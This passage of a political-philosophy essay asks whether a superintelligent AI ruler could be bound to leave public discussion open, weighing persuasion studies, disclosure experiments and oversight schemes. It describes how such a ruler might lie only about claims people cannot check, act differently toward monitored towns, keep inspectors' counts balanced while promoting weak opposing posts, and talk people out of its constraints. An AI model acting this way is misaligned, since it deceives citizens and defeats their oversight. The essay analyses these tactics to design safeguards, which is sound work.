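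Good results still matter a lot, and Lazar says they may matter most. He allows that a company can have temporary authority because it is competent, when no better institution exists. A superintelligent ruler might claim authority on the same grounds after an epidemic in which false cures had killed thousands. But Lazar says that anyone with this temporary authority has a duty to help bring about proper democratic control, so a ruler that meant to keep its power indefinitely couldn't rely on this exception.

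He even thinks that a benevolent dictatorship could in principle have a healthy public sphere, if people could use it to hold the government to account. This is close to what Kant hoped for in Prussia. But people can hold the government to account only if they can find others with the same complaint and draw many people's attention to it at once, which the ruler's curation could prevent.

### Knowing why, and knowing whom to trust

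Mill and Kant would also ask whether people understood the true conclusions they had reached. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that participants who felt persuaded by the AI mostly credited its rational, evidence-based approach. This is somewhat encouraging, because they had at least been given reasons. But people in the two-way experiments didn't seem to understand their conclusions, since their belief rose by about 14 points on average and then fell by 19 in the same sitting, depending on what the latest AI had told them.

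People steered towards the truth may not understand why it is true, but a patient ruler could fix this by teaching them the objections. Lack of understanding therefore counts against hurried steering more than against steering itself. Kant's worry that people will let guardians think for them is harder to remove, because relying on a guardian is even more comfortable when the guardian is always right.

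People also can't easily know whether the ruler is truthful. In the first of the two-way experiments, participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as about as unbiased as the one that argued against them, and its arguments as slightly stronger. Critics of rule by experts point out that following an expert helps you only if you can identify the expert more easily than you can judge the question. A superintelligence could prove its ability by curing diseases, but it would find it much harder to prove its honesty.

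Suppose the ruler makes 1,000 claims, and people can check 900 of them. An honest ruler would get all 900 right, but so would a dishonest one that lied only about the other 100, so people couldn't tell from a perfect record which one they had. The 100 claims they can't check might include the claim that they would be worse off governing themselves. In the experiments, the corrections came from researchers who knew when the AI had misled people. The ruler's subjects would also need somebody who knew when they were being misled, and a promise to be truthful would be worth little to them unless others could verify it.

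### A perfectly truthful ruler

Suppose the ruler says only true things, leaves no false impressions and teaches people until they understand. The case for steering is strongest on a question like whether a popular cancer remedy works, which has a true answer that patients want to know. They could partly check what the ruler told them by seeing who survived. Perhaps nobody gave the ruler the right to arrange what they read, but many patients would probably forgive that if it kept them from taking a useless drug.

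The ruler's steering is harder to defend in the case of the tax. Honest information about hospitals and shops doesn't settle how people should weigh one against the other, and the ruler's knowledge doesn't entitle it to lead them to an answer that everyone will have to live with. Estlund's and Lazar's objections apply fully here, even if every citizen is well informed and happy with the result.

The case for letting the ruler steer people towards the truth is weakest when they ask whether it should go on ruling, because that is where it has the most to lose. The answer depends on how much they value governing themselves, and although the ruler might tell them the truth about how they would manage without it, they couldn't check.

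## Could such a ruler bind itself to leave discussion open?

A ruler can bind itself only by giving somebody else the means to notice a broken promise and act on it. If it can cancel any rule it makes, its promises are only statements of what it intends for now. A superintelligent ruler that wanted to leave discussion open would therefore have to give up part of its final authority, and how much would depend on what it promised.

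### Limits on what the ruler says

The simplest promise is to take no side on contested questions. If the citizen asked about the tax, the ruler's AI would explain the likely effects on hospitals and small shops and let her decide what to think of it. The ruler would still have to defend its policies, but it could do so through one clearly marked office and keep its search engines, tutors and writing assistants neutral.

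AI developers have published similar rules. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, barred them from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda, including through selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. Under Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, the model should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. But these rules restrain the model more than the people who instruct it. In nearly all the persuasion experiments, commercial models argued for whichever side the researchers gave them. Each company can also rewrite its rules.

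The value of a promise to stay neutral on contested questions depends on which questions count as contested. Few people would want the ruler to be neutral about whether a cancer remedy works. But if the ruler could also classify its own right to rule as settled, it could keep arguing for that right without breaking its promise.

The ruler might also promise to say only what is accurate and to hide nothing important. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories, so a promise of accuracy would make many false conclusions harder to spread. To enforce the promise to hide nothing important, people need a way to learn what the ruler has left out. They could make the ruler register every inquiry before starting it, as major medical journals require for clinical trials.

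A ruler that published only its three favourable studies of the tax could raise readers' probability that the tax was good from 0.3 to 0.59. If a register showed that the ruler had run seven studies, and readers assumed the other four were unfavourable, that probability would instead fall from 0.3 to about 0.22. A superintelligence could get around the register by privately predicting the results and registering only the studies it expected to be favourable.

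The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The citizen would have trouble using such a law against the ruler. She would have to show that approving the tax had done somebody significant harm or was likely to, and a ruler that relied on well-chosen facts might not be using a banned technique.

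Limiting the speed and volume of the ruler's arguments would remove what seems to be AI's main advantage in conversation, since an AI held to roughly human speed and length only tied with coached debaters. But the number of conversations would also need a limit. A human persuader working 2,000 hours a year would take about 5,800 years to talk to 50 million adults for 14 minutes each, while the ruler could talk to all of them in an afternoon. It might promise to hold no more than one conversation with each person before a vote. People could check this more easily than a promise of neutrality, by counting the messages they got. Arguments that reached them through a friend's writing assistant would be harder to count.

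### Places the ruler does not control

If people could choose among independently run curators, the citizen might let a newspaper, a trade union or a small company rank the posts in her feed. Each curator would need access to everything people had posted, because a curator that received only a shortlist could only reorder the ruler's selection. The theory of competing persuaders requires the curators to be capable and to want different things. They would also need their own income, and their own AI models, since ten curators that rented one model from the ruler might give all ten feeds the same slant.

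The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives people a much smaller choice. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. But the platform still designs that version, and could satisfy the rule by showing everyone in the country the same twenty posts about hospitals. The option may also come too late for existing users, as switching off the algorithm seems to have done on X.

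The ruler could also leave some forums and archives unordered. A forum might show each reader pamphlets drawn at random. If citizens published 100,000 pamphlets a week and five million readers looked at ten each, every pamphlet would get about 500 readers, whatever its position on the tax. The forum could allow only one pamphlet per person to keep anyone from filling the draw with their own material. Somebody would then have to check that each author was a real person, and the ruler would be very good at inventing fake ones.

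An archive would keep dated copies of everything people published, in several places outside the ruler's control. Archivists could print a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters a word. Years later, anyone with the printed codes could tell whether the ruler had rewritten a file.

The weakness of both is that few people might use them, just as few of the Beijing students read the foreign news they had access to. But an archive can help people who never visit it, if a few historians do and can tell others what they find.

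### Telling people about the influence

Of the promises the ruler could make, disclosing its influence has the most experimental evidence behind it, and the results are mixed. For *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, then tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

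Some participants first read a warning that the model had learned from material favouring the party they opposed. The strongest version added true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Democrats read about his million-dollar donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read about the money he gave to help re-elect Joe Biden.

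The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw this warning, and by 1.20 points among people who saw none. Of those who had held the belief strongly, 22% completely reversed their view with the warning, compared with 34% without it. A vaguer warning, that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, had no detectable effect.

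Later experiments found larger reductions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot promoting a policy. The chatbot shifted their opinions by 12.6 points with no disclosure and by 13.1 when it was labeled as an AI. When participants also read its instructions, including the one to conceal its aim, the shift was only 6.3 points.

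In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that short warnings cut persuasion by about 48% among 3,208 Americans. The basic warning explained that people can prompt a chatbot to persuade or manipulate, and that it may emphasize one side. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. The vague warning that failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment described bias as a fault that developers were trying to fix. People may become more careful when they learn that somebody could be trying to persuade them.

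So openness can weaken persuasion more than the experiments with conspiracy believers and the bank's chatbot suggested, but it doesn't always. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot still had a persuasion rate of 55.5% when people saw an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels. That was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels, a difference that could have been chance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed labels changed what people thought of a flattering AI, but not how much its advice influenced them.

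Warnings may work best when people have something to argue against. After the strongest warning, DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants wrote more and argued more with ChatGPT. Arguing is easy in a political conversation, because the chatbot states a position and the user can reply. A writing assistant puts its suggestion into the writer's own essay, so she has nobody to answer. This may partly explain why warnings failed with writing assistants.

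Being on guard also doesn't help people notice what an AI leaves out. A citizen who has read a warning can reject her writing assistant's sentence about hospitals, but the warning won't help her think of the shops. Warnings may be more useful when people can see the evidence themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with advice from a biased AI, and a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted.

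This explanation is still partly a guess, because the experiments differ in subject and wording. It also doesn't explain why a similar warning failed with conspiracy believers, who had plenty to argue against. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently when an AI is trying to change factual beliefs.

Current law mostly requires the kind of label that had no effect. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. But at least 98% of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognized the chatbot as an AI without a label, and subjects of an AI ruler would hardly need one either. The EU's rules on political advertising come closer to what worked, but they don't cover chatbots. They require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data for targeting, to explain how they chose the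 recipients.

Full disclosure left about half of the chatbot's effect in place, and disclosure might do less if people saw it every day. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes research in which people come to treat repeated warnings as background text, and suggests that they may even take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. Disclosure can also be too general to be useful. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) points out that a system can disclose that it adapts its replies to each listener's mood without revealing when or how it adapted a particular reply. A ruler's disclosure might have the same gap.

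Even a well-meaning ruler would have reasons to stop disclosing its attempts to steer discussion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants wanted stronger penalties for the campaign once they knew what its chatbot was doing. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also made people less willing to accept what most economists consider a correction. A ruler sure it was right could easily decide that its warnings were doing harm. People would also mostly have to trust what it disclosed.

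### Groups the ruler leaves alone

Outsiders could measure the ruler's influence if it agreed, before it took power, to let other curators, tutors and writing assistants serve some towns. The outsiders would choose these towns at random and compare them with the rest of the country after a vote on the tax. If they could assign people individually, 10,000 in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 2 percentage points. Assigning whole towns would require more people, because neighbours influence each other. An influence too small to detect could still decide a close vote.

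The ruler might behave differently towards the people it expected the researchers to study. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr prevented this by never telling the chatbot which disclosure its partner had seen. It would be hard to hide such information from a superintelligence. But the researchers could wait until after the vote to pick at random whom to survey in the rest of the country. A ruler that wanted to hide its steering would then have to stop steering nearly everyone.

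The ruler could also corrupt the comparison by influencing the material used to train the separate towns' AI models. The residents might eventually ask for the ruler's tutors because those tutors were better.

### Checks that fail together

The ruler would be responsible for enforcing these promises against itself. Human governments reduce this problem with several checks, so that one can work when another fails. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this approach depends on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds.

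Rost's example is a central bank. The bank's reasoning may be hard to follow, but legislators can question its officials, see whether it has met its inflation target and replace its leaders. These checks can work separately because legislators, with help from economists, understand enough to judge the bank. If they could not judge it at all, they wouldn't understand its published reasons or know whether its answers were good or when to replace its leaders.

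Suppose three overseers each miss 20% of the ruler's breaches. If they miss them independently, all three will miss less than 1% of breaches. If each misses exactly the breaches that are too complicated for any human to understand, all three will miss the same 20%, and adding a fourth human overseer would make no difference.

Better tools might solve part of this problem. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people can't see how an AI reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they can see its reasoning but can't follow it. Publishing a secret ranking rule would end the opacity, but people might read every line and still not see that the rule would lead 50 million readers to approve the tax. Rost adds that a superintelligence could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. If inspectors counted posts for and against the tax, the ruler could keep the numbers equal but promote the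 weakest posts against the tax.

Rost's conclusion is bleak even though the paper considers a more limited AI that at least tries to fulfil a specified mandate, which humans can formally revoke. A ruler with final authority would be harder to hold to its promises. But Rost also thinks that better technology or institutions might fix some of these failures, and that several superintelligent systems checking each other could change the analysis.

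The argument is strongest when a broken promise is hard to recognize, as with a promise to stay neutral. It is weaker for promises to limit the ruler's messages or leave the archive unaltered, because people can count messages and compare digital fingerprints of the archive without understanding the ruler. They would still need some way to stop the ruler if it broke such a promise.

Rost leaves open the possibility that a capable AI would accept correction voluntarily because it governs better when people trust it. Powerful people have given up power before. The Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But Cincinnatus lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't. A superintelligent ruler might not have to fear its subjects.

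### Promises made before the ruler takes power

People would have the most influence over the terms before the ruler took office. They could put the archive and the independent curators on computers the ruler did not control, and build limits into the ruler itself. Built-in limits are less certain. According to Rost, nobody has yet shown how to build constraints that such a capable system could not get around.

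The ruler might escape its promises by persuading people to release it from them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a "super-persuader" that can talk almost anyone into almost any position or deal, unless they have help from a similarly powerful AI. As an illustration, they suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or an "AI guardian" approved the deal. Under the adviser condition, a vote to repeal the ruler's promises would be valid only if voters had advisers the ruler didn't make. Kant would presumably have preferred an adviser to a guardian, since the citizen would still make the decision.

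Bostrom and colleagues also want governments to be able to adapt their rules and, where necessary, slow events down so that people can keep up. That, and the chance that the founders made mistakes, is a reason to make the promises hard to repeal but not permanent. The founders could require two votes for repeal, a year apart, and forbid the ruler to argue for it. If the ruler broke that rule before the first vote, most of its influence might have worn off by the second, as happened within months in the contest with experts. But if the ruler kept arguing all year, the delay would achieve little.

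Other AI systems could do some of the checking that humans could not. They might predict how a ranking rule would affect opinion, or find the important fact missing from the ruler's account of the tax. This is the best answer to Rost's argument, because the overseers' understanding could then grow with the ruler's. Some checks would need only an ordinary computer. If the ruler published its ranking rule and the posts it had ranked, anyone could rerun the rule and see whether it produced the same feed.

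The harder checks would need AI systems about as capable as the ruler, which might not exist. Bostrom and colleagues warn that whoever first builds a superintelligence could gain enough of an advantage to leave everyone else with little say in the future. The checkers would therefore have to exist before the ruler took power, with their own computers and electricity. They should have different interests from the ruler and different origins, since copies of it might share its blind spots. People would then also be relying on the checkers' goodwill, but deceiving people would require several systems to cooperate.

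### Which promises need the most goodwill

The table ranks the promises by how much they depend on the ruler's continued goodwill, from least to most. It assumes founders set up the outside institutions before the ruler took power. A ruler that controlled the police and the army could still close any of these institutions by force, but everyone would then know it had broken its promise.

| Promise | How people could notice a breach | What still depends on the ruler |
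|---|---|---|
| Unordered forums and archives | Fingerprints that no longer match, or a draw that isn't random | Not seizing them or flooding them with invented authors |
| Independent curators | Feeds that all begin to agree | Giving curators every post and not buying their loyalty |
| Limits on speed and volume | Counting messages | Not arguing through channels that nobody counts |
| Outside experiments | Differences between groups | Staying away from the separate towns |
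| Disclosure | Comparing its reports with archives and experiments | Reporting influence that others can't detect |
| Accuracy and completeness | Checking individual claims and registered studies | Choosing which facts matter |
| Taking no side | Judging whether its answers lean one way | Deciding what is contested and avoiding subtle bias |

This ranking is a matter of judgement, and some neighbouring promises could swap places. The promise of accuracy would rank higher if capable AI checkers existed, because they could look for what the ruler had left out. The promise of a choice among curators would fall to near the bottom if all the curators depended on the ruler's models.

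The promises that depend least on the ruler's goodwill may also do the least for most people. An archive could preserve the citizen's pamphlet for centuries without gaining it any more readers before the vote. A ruler that took no side would protect everyone who asked it about the tax, including people who had never heard of the archive. But they would have little way to tell if it began to take sides.
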